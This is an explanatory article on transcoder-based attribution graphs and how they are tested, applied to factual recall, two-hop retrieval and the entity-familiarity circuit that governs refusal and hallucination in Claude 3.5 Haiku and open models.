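# Factual recall and two-hop retrieval circuits in transcoder attribution graphs

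## Transcoders, attribution graphs and how they are tested

The language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The prompt does not mention Texas. The model may first identify the state and then retrieve its capital, or it may have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin from its training text. The output alone does not show which.

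An attribution graph is a diagram of a language model's internal computation on one prompt. It shows which internal units were active, how strongly each one raised or lowered the others, and how those effects add up to the predicted word. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic set out the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) and tried it on a small 18-layer research model called 18L. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. Both studies belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the parts inside it. In this field, a "circuit" is a set of parts and connections that together produce some behaviour.

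### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. The models discussed here are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector at a position and adds something to it. This running vector is called the residual stream, and each position has its own. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the last position into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. A fixed formula then turns the logits into probabilities.

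Attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers both add to the residual stream. Attention layers move information between positions. At the word "is", for instance, an attention layer can copy information that earlier layers wrote at "Dallas". An attention layer has several heads working in parallel, and each head does two separable jobs. It computes an attention pattern, which is a set of weights for how much to draw from each earlier position (the QK circuit), and it applies a fixed linear map to whatever it copies (the OV circuit). MLP layers process each position on its own. An MLP layer multiplies the residual stream by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get its output. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the layer's neurons.

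Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps of a layer, in slightly fuller notation, as

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

where $h$ runs over the attention heads. Since each layer only adds, the residual stream at any height is the token's embedding plus the sum of everything the earlier layers wrote. All the bookkeeping of attribution graphs rests on this. One complication is normalization: before a layer reads the stream, the model rescales it by a measure of its size, and that rescaling is not linear.

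Listing the neurons that fired mostly fails to explain why a model answers "Austin", because neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation for this polysemanticity is superposition. A model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. A researcher who sees one neuron fire on "Dallas" therefore learns very little about what the model is doing with Dallas.

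### From neurons to transcoder features

Interpretability researchers therefore look for better units than neurons. One early approach was the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that reconstructs the model's activations at one point from a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. These units are called features, and many of them match a concept that a person can name.

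A sparse autoencoder describes what is present at one point in the model, but not how an MLP layer turns its input into its output. To learn how a feature before the layer affects a feature after it, one still has to go through all the neurons in between, each with its own nonlinearity, and the answer holds only for the input studied. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one sentence may show that this feature helped activate a later feature, but not whether English surnames would have done the same, or whether the later feature sometimes stays inactive when the Polish one is active.

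A transcoder gets round this by imitating the MLP layer itself. It receives the same input as the MLP layer, and training pushes its output towards the MLP layer's output. In between it has far more units than the MLP layer has neurons, and a penalty in training keeps nearly all of them at zero on any given token. Each feature comes with two vectors. The encoder vector determines how strongly the feature activates, given the residual stream. The decoder vector is what the feature adds to the output when it is active, scaled by the activation. The direct effect of one feature on a later feature at the same position is then a product of two terms,

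$$\text{activation of the earlier feature} \times (\text{its decoder vector} \cdot \text{the later feature's encoder vector}),$$

and only the first term depends on the prompt. The dot product is a fixed property of the trained weights.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether transcoder features are harder to interpret than sparse autoencoder features, since that would make transcoders of little use. They mixed 50 random features of each kind from Pythia-410M, a small open model, and judged them without knowing which was which. They found 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features interpretable.

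### Cross-layer transcoders

The transcoders of 2024 were per-layer, meaning that a feature that reads at layer 5 writes only to that layer's MLP output. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features also read at one layer but write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a separate decoder vector for each layer.

Let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^{\ell}$ the output of the real MLP there. The activations of the CLT features at layer $\ell$ are

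$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

where the rows of $W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}$ are the encoder vectors, and JumpReLU is a function that outputs zero for anything below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. The CLT's reconstruction of the MLP output is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

so that features from layer 1 up to layer $\ell$ all contribute. A per-layer transcoder would keep only the term with $\ell' = \ell$. Training minimizes the sum of two losses:

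$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\right\|^2, \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c \cdot \left\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\right\| \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes feature activity. Here $N$ is the number of features per layer, $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors joined end to end, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants the researcher chooses. The tanh function rises steadily for small values and levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty approximates the number of active features. The penalty multiplies each activation by the size of the feature's decoder vectors because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making activations tiny and compensating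 with huge decoder vectors.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes, with up to 10 million features in total for 18L and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. On an average token, only 88 features are active in the largest CLT for 18L and 235 in the largest for Haiku. They used roughly 3 billion tokens of training text for 18L and 16 billion for Haiku. Their estimate for Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, may be more useful to people outside a large laboratory. A CLT with 2 million features would take about 210 hours to train on a single H100, a standard data-centre chip.

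A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can shorten attribution graphs by combining features that repeat across layers. Models often write the same information at successive layers. One likely reason is that the residual stream grows in magnitude with depth, so old information fades relative to new unless it is amplified. Per-layer transcoders have a separate feature for each repetition, and all of these features appear in the graph. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1. Long chains are tedious to read, and they break if the transcoder lacks the right feature at any step.

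This collapse can hide steps in the original model's computation. In the per-layer graph for the same prompt, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and then the Copenhagen and Denmark features kept reinforcing each other in later layers. The CLT graph shows none of this back-and-forth. If the original model works this way, the CLT graph gets the mechanism wrong, even though it looks cleaner. I think this matters for two-step facts, where the question is the order of events between a city and its state or country.

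Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with per-layer transcoders on GPT-2, an older open model, using transcoders with roughly equal numbers of parameters. CLTs generally performed better, though per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse. Much of the later work on open models uses per-layer transcoders because they are easier to train.

### Building a graph for one prompt

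Replacing a model's MLP layers with a trained CLT's reconstructions produces the replacement model. This is only a rough copy of the original because small errors at one layer feed into the next. For 18L, its top prediction matched the original's on about half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a closer copy for each prompt, called a local replacement model.

To build the local replacement model, researchers run the original model on the prompt and record the attention patterns, the normalization divisors, and the output of every MLP layer. They then freeze the attention patterns and divisors at their recorded values. At every layer and token position, they subtract the CLT's reconstruction from the real MLP output and add the difference back as a constant, which becomes an error node in the graph. With this correction, the local replacement model gives exactly the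 same output as the original on that prompt. Because the error nodes force this match, it is not evidence that the CLT's reconstruction is accurate. It does guarantee that the graph accounts for the real output, including the part that comes from error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

Freezing removes every nonlinearity except the thresholds of the features themselves. Between the output of one feature and the input of the next there are now only additions and fixed linear maps, and this makes exact bookkeeping possible. (It also means that the graph records what an attention head carried from one position to another and leaves out why the head attended there.)

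The nodes of the graph are the active features at each position, the token embeddings, the error nodes, and the candidate output tokens. An edge runs from a source $s$ to a target $t$, and its weight is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the linear weight between the two. For a pair of CLT features that weight is

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{\ell}\; W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

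The sum runs over all the layers that the source writes to before the target reads. The matrix $J_{\ell}$ stands for every linear route from the source's position at layer $\ell$ to the target's position at layer $\ell_t$. A route may go straight up the residual stream or pass through one or more attention heads, in which case it is multiplied by each head's frozen attention weight and linear map. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer*, the paper on their open-source version of the method, that a single backward pass from the target feature gives the direct effect of all earlier nodes on it, so nobody has to enumerate the routes by hand.

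The incoming edges of a feature add up to its preactivation, the number that goes into JumpReLU. An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose a "Texas" feature has three sources:

| Source | Activation × weight | Edge | Share of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature | 3.0 × 0.8 | 2.4 | 83% |
| "state" feature | 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.3 | 10% |
| Error node | (constant) | 0.2 | 7% |

The preactivation is 2.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 2.9. If the feature's threshold is 1.0, the feature is active with strength 2.9, and the graph attributes 83% of that to "Dallas". Without "Dallas", the input is 0.5, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls to zero rather than to 17% of 2.9. The shares describe exactly what went into the sum on this prompt, but they are not enough to predict the effect of a change, which is one reason the method also needs experiments.

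A graph also covers only one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues in the joint report compare graphs to "execution traces", which can show how a model got to Austin in this case but not directly how it stores facts in general. Ameisen and colleagues tried to get the general picture from the decoder-encoder products, which do not depend on the prompt, but ran into interference. Because millions of features share one residual stream, nearly every pair has some nonzero weight between them, and many of the largest weights connect features that are never active together. Restricting the analysis to one prompt removes most of that noise.

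### Influence

An edge covers one direct step. To find out how much a feature matters for the answer, one has to follow all the paths from it to the output, however long. The procedure starts from a table of all the edges, takes absolute values, and rescales each node's incoming edges so that they sum to 1. Call this matrix $A$, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Then $A$ holds the paths of length one, $A^2$ the paths of length two, and so on, and the total is

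$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and an entry of $B$ adds up the strengths of all paths between two nodes. A node's influence is its entry in the row for the output token, or the average of its entries for several output tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Because of the absolute values, influence measures importance regardless of sign, so a feature that strongly suppresses the answer can have as much influence as one that promotes it.

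To continue the invented example, suppose the output "Austin" gets 70% of its input from the "Texas" feature, 20% directly from "Dallas", and 10% from another error node. The influence of "Texas" is 0.70. "Dallas" has an influence of 0.78, with 0.20 from its direct path and 0.70 × 0.83, or 0.58, from its path through "Texas". The "state" feature has 0.07. The error node behind "Texas" has 0.05 and the one behind the output has 0.10, so 0.15 of the influence comes from something the transcoder failed to capture.

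### The replacement and completeness scores

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) gives compact definitions of two scores that summarize how much of a graph runs through features and how much through error nodes. The replacement score is the fraction of input-to-output paths, weighted by strength, that pass only through features. The completeness score is the average fraction of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, weighted by the node's influence.

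If the "Dallas" and "state" features in the invented example get all of their input from the tokens, the replacement score is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. The output node has 90% of its input accounted for, "Texas" has 93%, and the other two features have 100%. Weighting the output by 1 and the features by their influence gives a completeness score of 0.94. Completeness is the more lenient score because an error node that enters halfway along a path makes the whole path count against the replacement score, but reduces the completeness score only through its share of one node's input.

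A pair of graphs from Ameisen and colleagues shows how much the two can differ. The prompt is "Examiner interviews are available via", and the model continues with "telephone".

| Transcoder for 18L | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer, 10 million features | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer, 10 million features | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The per-layer graph explains each node almost as well as the cross-layer graph does, but its paths are longer, and every extra step can add error. As a rough check, two steps that each keep 80% would leave 64% of a path intact, while four steps that each keep 78% would leave 37%.

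These scores measure how much the transcoder covers, and a graph can score well and still describe a mechanism that the original model does not use. They also rise when more features are active per token, so scores from different transcoders are hard to compare. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open library for training CLTs, gives a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, but these scores don't show that those two models are better understood than 18L. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features and graphs, has stricter versions of these scores. As *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines them, only features that the user has put into a labelled group count in favour of the graph.

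### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the graph is pruned in two passes. The first ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones that together hold 80% of the total. The second scores each remaining edge by its share of the target's input times the target's influence, and keeps the top ones that together hold 98% of the total score. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of thresholds is subjective. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), for example, uses 80% for nodes and 95% for edges. With the default settings, pruning keeps about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the full graph explained.

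Ameisen and colleagues list the effects of different node thresholds for one prompt, in which 18L has to complete an acronym. They count pruned nodes as errors here.

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

One could also get a small graph by training a sparser transcoder. The joint report found that combining sparser training with pruning works best, with about five to ten times as many active features during training as the final graph should have.

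A person then has to interpret what is left. The main evidence for what a feature means is the text snippets on which it activates and the output tokens it promotes or suppresses. Features in early layers are usually easy to interpret because many respond to one particular word. Many features in late layers are also easy because they raise the probability of a particular token, and these are conventionally given labels such as "say Austin" or "say a capital". Features in the middle layers are more abstract, so their labels are less certain.

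Several features often do the same job on a prompt, and the researchers group these into a supernode. For example, when 18L has to abbreviate the made-up title "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features activate on "Digital", each sensitive to different spellings or contexts of the word. The researchers group them because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym and all three features influence the same later nodes. In other cases, they group features by the contexts that activate them or by the tokens they promote, whichever is relevant to the claim. They tried to automate the grouping by clustering but found no method that covered all the cases they needed.

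The simplified diagrams in both Anthropic papers show supernodes. They include only part of the full graph, selected first by the pruning algorithm and then by hand. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not compute scores for these diagrams because the diagrams leave out uninteresting but necessary parts. For instance, a diagram of an addition problem omits the features for "this is a math problem".

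### Testing a graph's claims

A graph describes the local replacement model, and the original model may work differently. Researchers test this by changing some features inside the original model and checking whether the effects match the graph.

The simplest intervention is to suppress a supernode. Researchers usually do this by negative steering, which means multiplying the activations of its features by a negative number, often −1. Setting the activations to zero frequently has too little effect to change the prediction. The researchers' explanation is that the features capture only part of the mechanism, so the rest still operates when they are removed. The strength needed varies between supernodes. In the acronym example, the supernode for "say a word with A in second place" contained a single feature, and multiplying its activation by −1 barely changed the output, while −5 had a visible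 effect. This freedom to choose the strength weakens the evidence somewhat, because a large effect at −5 shows that the output is sensitive to the feature but is a poor guide to how much the feature contributed without the intervention.

CLT features raise a further difficulty because each one writes to many layers. If we added the change to the residual stream at every layer while the model runs, the change at layer 2 would alter what the MLP at layer 3 computes, and that altered output may already contain the effect that the feature's layer-3 decoder represents. Adding the layer-3 change would then count the effect twice, and the excess could become large over many layers.

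Constrained patching avoids the double counting. The researcher picks a range of layers, say 1 to 5, and adds the change in the feature's contribution at each layer to the MLP output recorded there on the undisturbed run. She holds the MLP outputs at these new values throughout the range, and the model runs freely after it. Attention patterns stay frozen at their original values, as in the graph. Iterative patching instead recomputes the features within the range, which lets indirect effects build up there, but the repeated encoding and decoding tends to accumulate errors.

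Inside the intervention range, an intervention always confirms the graph's direct edges, because the same linear weights produce both the edges and the measured effects. Suppose a graph has "Dallas" exciting "Texas", "Texas" exciting "say Austin", and "say Austin" raising the output. Suppressing "Dallas" may lower "Texas" automatically, so the informative test is whether "say Austin" and the output also fall, in layers where the model runs freely. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat effects on the model's output as the most important check. They also fixed their labels and groupings before measuring any effects, so the results could not bias those choices.

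The choice of range remains open, and Ameisen and colleagues generally report the range with the largest effect. The graph can sometimes be used to predict how the range changes the effect. On the acronym prompt, the features for "Analytics" act on the output mostly through "say" features at layer 13 and above. Extending the range past layer 13 should therefore weaken the intervention, because the patch then holds fixed the outputs through which the effect would have to pass.

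Suppressing a group of features can show that the group matters, but many kinds of damage will stop a model from saying "Austin". Swapping features is a stricter test. The researcher runs a second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas, and finds the features that have the same role there as the Texas features, which should be features for California. She then returns to the Dallas prompt, suppresses the Texas features and activates the California ones at a strength she chooses. If the model's choice of capital depends on first identifying the state, the output should change to "Sacramento", which a general disruption of the model is unlikely to produce. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* adds a more direct control for accidental effects by applying the same intervention to an equal number of randomly chosen features from outside the labelled groups, spread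 over the same layers.

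## Recalling one attribute of a person

Ameisen and colleagues used a simpler prompt than the Dallas one, "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which requires one fact instead of two. 18L, their 18-layer research model, completes it with "basketball" at 65% confidence. The words "plays the sport of" narrow the answer to sports, and the name narrows it to things connected with Jordan. Each of these clues has its own path to the output in the attribution graph.

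### The sport path and the Jordan path

The sport path starts at the tokens "plays" and "sport". They activate features for sport in general and "say a sport" features, which raise the logits of "basketball", "football" and other sports. Nothing on this path is specific to Jordan, so on its own it would make the model's choice of sport more or less random.

The Jordan path starts at the name with a group of features labelled "Michael Jordan and other celebrities". These activate features related to basketball, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football". The negative edge to "football" matters because the sport path raises "football" as well as "basketball".

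Some groups, including the Michael Jordan features and the features for "sport of" and "game of", also have a direct edge to the "basketball" logit. Attention heads carry what the Michael Jordan features wrote at "Jordan" to the last position, where it raises the logit without processing by a later MLP layer. Part of the association between Jordan and basketball is therefore in the weights of attention heads, which the transcoder does not replace.

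The group of features at "Jordan" is more varied than its label implies. It includes features that respond to "Michael", a layer-1 feature for the token pair "Michael Jordan", features for other celebrities, and polysemantic features that fire on Michael Jordan and on unrelated things. One of the polysemantic features responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues kept such features in the group if part of what they respond to was relevant to the prompt.

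The layer-1 feature shows how early the model joins the two halves of the name. Attention must already have copied "Michael" to the position of "Jordan" by that point. Layer 1 is the earliest layer where such a feature could exist, because 18L has no MLP in layer 0. But there is no single "Michael Jordan" feature that everything else depends on. Suppressing the group affects all of its features at once, so the result doesn't show which one is responsible for "basketball".

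The steering experiments support the idea of two parallel paths. Suppressing the sport features had a large effect on the answer but a comparatively small effect on the Jordan features. Suppressing the Jordan features likewise affected the answer but had little effect on the sport features. If one group worked only by activating the other, suppressing the earlier group should also have weakened the later one. Suppressing the basketball features between Jordan and the output also had a large effect on the answer, as expected if they carry much of the Jordan path.

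Lindsey and colleagues found the same parallel structure in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so it isn't limited to the small research model. When they asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, one pathway depended on the Jordan features and was specific to basketball, and a general "say a sport" pathway responded to the word "sport".

### Additive recall

Each path can raise several candidates, and the two together still identify the answer as long as only the right one gets support from both. The invented example below shows how much each path adds to the logits of five candidates.

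| Candidate | Sport path | Jordan path | Total logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 3 | 3 | 6 | 90.5% |
| football | 3 | −1 | 2 | 1.7% |
| tennis | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.7% |
| NBA | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4.5% |
| Chicago | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.7% |

The probabilities come from the softmax, the formula that language models use to convert logits $z_i$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With the sport path alone, "basketball" and "football" would tie at about 41% each, as would "basketball" and "NBA" with the Jordan path alone. Together, the two paths put "basketball" at over 90%.

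The combined result is so lopsided because adding logits multiplies odds. The Jordan path adds 3 to the "basketball" logit and subtracts 1 from the "football" logit. This widens the gap between them by 4, which changes the odds of "basketball" over "football" from 1:1 to $e^4$:1, or about 55:1. Raising "basketball" multiplies the odds by about 20, and lowering "football" multiplies them by about 2.7.

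The example also shows why suppressing either path damages the answer while leaving the other path unchanged. Setting the Jordan column to zero restores the tie between "basketball" and "football". Reversing its signs, as researchers do when they steer with a factor of −1, makes "football" the most likely answer, at about 86%. The sport column does not change in either case.

This account of recall is older than cross-layer transcoders. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied prompts of the same form, mainly in the open model Pythia-2.8b, and described recall as additive if it meets three conditions:

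- several components each directly raise the logit of the correct answer;
- their effects on the other candidates differ in kind, so that they aren't just copies of one another;
- the correct answer gains from their combination, even where a single component would put something else first.

Their example is a model that has to determine whether a number is divisible by 6. It could memorize the multiples of 6, or it could combine two simpler circuits. One would add 1 to the logit for "true" if the number is divisible by 2, the other would add 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant would subtract 1.5. The total is then 0.5 for 12, −0.5 for 4 and 9, and −1.5 for 5. It is positive only for multiples of 6, although no part of the model tests for divisibility by 6.

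Chughtai and colleagues worked with whole attention heads and MLP layers because their method had no transcoder features. The residual stream is a sum, and the step from there to the logits is close to linear, so they could calculate how much each head directly added to each word's logit. They then split each head's contribution by the position it had copied from. They called a head a subject head if the name contributed at least ten times as much as the relation words ("plays the sport of") to the head's effect on the correct answer. Relation heads had the opposite ratio, and mixed heads fell in between.

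Subject heads extracted facts about the person even when those facts were irrelevant to the prompt. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still added substantially to the logit for "basketball". Relation heads raised the logits for many sports or many countries without favouring the correct one, and the MLP layers at the last position did much the same. Chughtai and colleagues also replaced the outputs of the top relation heads with outputs from other prompts. On average the model performed no worse, so what these heads contribute apparently does not depend on who the sentence is about.

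The match with 18L is close. Chughtai and colleagues credit the attention head that carries "basketball" over from "Jordan", while in the graph the credit goes to the features whose output the head carries. Any edge between two positions in an attribution graph already includes the heads along the way, so the two accounts largely describe the same flow of information. The graph also shows the suppression of "football", which the additive definition leaves out because it only concerns what raises the correct answer.

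Chughtai and colleagues speculate that models recall facts this way, rather than looking up only the fact they need, because combining several shallow circuits is easier than building a deep one with many sequential steps. Recalling irrelevant facts also does little harm. For example, it hardly matters that a subject head adds 3 to "NBA" if "basketball" ends up at 6.

They also suggest that this mechanism partly explains the reversal curse, the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". The circuit maps a name to an attribute. Training on sentences in that order strengthens the lookup from A to B, but the circuit has no lookup from B to A. They call their evidence for this indirect.

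The steering results may overstate how independent the two paths are. The experiments on 18L froze the attention patterns, so neither the graph nor the steering would reveal whether the word "sport" makes a head attend more to "Jordan". Chughtai and colleagues did find that the relation affected where some subject heads attended. In their preliminary results on larger models, relation heads depended more on the subject. Mixed heads also make the two paths harder to separate, because by the later layers some information about the subject has already reached the relation tokens.

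### How Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer

Lindsey and colleagues tested a name that Haiku has no facts about. They gave Haiku the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the formatting of a conversation, and it continued with "Pickleball". Sentences like this usually end with a sport, so a model trained to continue text is likely to guess one. In terms of additive recall, the sport path seems to have produced this answer, with no equivalent of the Jordan path to add useful information from the name.

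Developers use fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, partly to discourage such guesses. When a user asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays and requested a one-word answer, it apologized and said it could not find a definitive record of such a sports figure.

In the attribution graph for the start of that apology, features related to sports still push the model to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. The latter are active when the assistant questions the premise of a request or says that it lacks the information to respond.

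Two groups of features feed the "can't answer" features. One group fires on nearly any conversation between a human and an assistant. The other, the "unknown name" features, gets its input from the tokens of "Michael Batkin" and from a general feature for first names. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model refuses by default in a conversation and treats a name as unfamiliar unless something counteracts this.

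For a familiar name such as Michael Jordan, features for the person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. On the Jordan question, every "can't answer" feature was either inactive or weaker than on the Batkin question.

This circuit is hard to find with attribution graphs because the graphs normally include only active features, and the explanation here depends on inactive ones. Ameisen and colleagues describe the workaround. The researchers compared a prompt about a known person with one about an unknown person, selected features that were active on at least one of the two, and looked for what was suppressing some of them on the prompt about the known person. This requires guessing in advance what might be missing, so it loses some of the advantage of a method meant to work without hypotheses.

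Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit in both directions. On the Batkin question, they activated the "known answer" and "known entity" features. This suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. On the Jordan question, they inhibited the "known answer" features, and Haiku sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". The Batkin result is stronger because the false answers matched the hypothesis, which predicts that Haiku will name some sport once the refusal is suppressed.

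The same circuit can go wrong without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not co-write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the Haiku study and is less well known, it replied that it could not confidently name a paper.

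On the Batson prompt, the "can't answer" features were active and received input from the assistant features and from two features that appear to represent unknown names. The "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were all inactive. When the researchers switched them on, the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features weakened and Haiku made up an answer. Stronger interventions had a larger effect.

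This suggested that Karpathy's name might be activating the "known answer" features even though the model couldn't name one of his papers. Several of those features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they were suppressing the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. When the researchers substantially inhibited the "known answer" features, the suppressed features recovered and Haiku eventually refused.

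Weak recognition could be enough. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1.5 and gets an input of 2 from the conversation format.

- For Batkin, the "unknown name" features add another 2. The total of 4 is well above the threshold, and the feature is active.
- For Jordan, the "unknown name" features add nothing and the "known answer" features subtract 4. The total is −2, and the feature is silent.
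- For Karpathy, the "unknown name" features add 0.5 and the "known answer" features subtract only 1.5. The total is 1, so the feature is still silent.

This sum measures only how familiar the name is, not whether the model has the particular fact in question. Familiarity is usually a good guide, but it fails when the person is famous and the question is obscure. Lindsey and colleagues call the mechanism a possible simple form of metacognition, meaning knowledge of one's own knowledge. They are unsure whether it involves more than a plausible guess about which topics the model is likely to know.

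The evidence has gaps. The interventions needed strengths that were high compared with the features' normal activations, and Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism. Also, activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question did not make Haiku refuse, which goes against the hypothesis that an unfamiliar name triggers refusal.

The circuit could still be correct if the "known answer" features, which were still active in that experiment, outweighed the "unknown name" features. The "unknown name" features would then be a minor input, and the decision would depend mostly on whether the "known answer" features are active.

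### Familiarity and refusal in other models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found a circuit similar to Haiku's in open models (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024), and Lindsey and colleagues present their own results as corroboration. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They excluded the rest.

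They then examined sparse autoencoder features at the last token of each name. For each feature, they calculated how often it was active on known entities minus how often it was active on unknown ones, or the reverse, and chose the features that best separated the two across all four entity types. The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma-2-2B, the known-entity feature fires on "Michael Jordan" and the unknown-entity feature fires on "Michael Joordan". The same two features distinguish the film "12 Angry Men" from the nonexistent "20 Angry Men".

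To test whether these features affect refusals, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model refuse almost every time, for all four types of entity. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights, so that no layer could write to it, greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-entity feature lowered the refusal rate only slightly, although in one example it led the model to invent facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

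The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before any fine-tuning for conversation, so the base model must already distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names. Fine-tuning probably connected this distinction to refusals. This fits Haiku well, since its "can't answer" features get their default input from the conversation format.

The two studies disagree about whether the "unknown" or the "known" features have the stronger effect. In Gemma-2-2B, the unknown-entity feature could make the model refuse even when asked about a well-known basketball player. In Haiku, the "unknown name" features could not do this, but the "known answer" features produced false answers when the researchers activated them strongly enough.

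Differences in attention may be part of the reason. Ferrando and colleagues found that the unknown-entity feature reduces how much later heads attend to the name, including the heads that normally extract its attributes. That would weaken the Jordan path at its source. The Anthropic interventions froze attention patterns, so an "unknown name" feature that works this way would appear to do very little in them. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation on Haiku. The steering strengths also differ. Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as long as the residual stream, which could have effects that the feature never has in normal use.

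Familiarity with a name may not be the right thing to measure. Karpathy, for example, would count as known by almost any standard. In a separate experiment, Ferrando and colleagues left out the refusals and compared Gemma's correct answers with its errors. They found a feature, active on text about undisclosed or uncertain information, that tended to be stronger before an error. Its area under the ROC curve for separating errors from correct answers was 73, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The model's activations therefore contain some information about whether a particular answer will be wrong, beyond whether the name is familiar, but the signal is weak and the model often answers anyway.

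Later work has confirmed that refusals are easy to switch on and off, and has raised doubts about whether other models share Haiku's default. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), which extends this research to Polish, reports that steering can suppress refusals as easily as induce them. It also notes that a model relying on familiarity refuses more often when asked about obscure entities, which makes it less useful to people who ask about them.

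Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 784 factual questions. The model answered 235 correctly, refused 147 and got 402 wrong. All 147 refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended. On 153 questions about obscure earlier facts, it was wrong about two-thirds of the time and never refused. If unfamiliarity triggered refusals in this model, it should have refused some of these questions too. The refusals seem to depend on the recent date, which nearly all the questions about later events mention.

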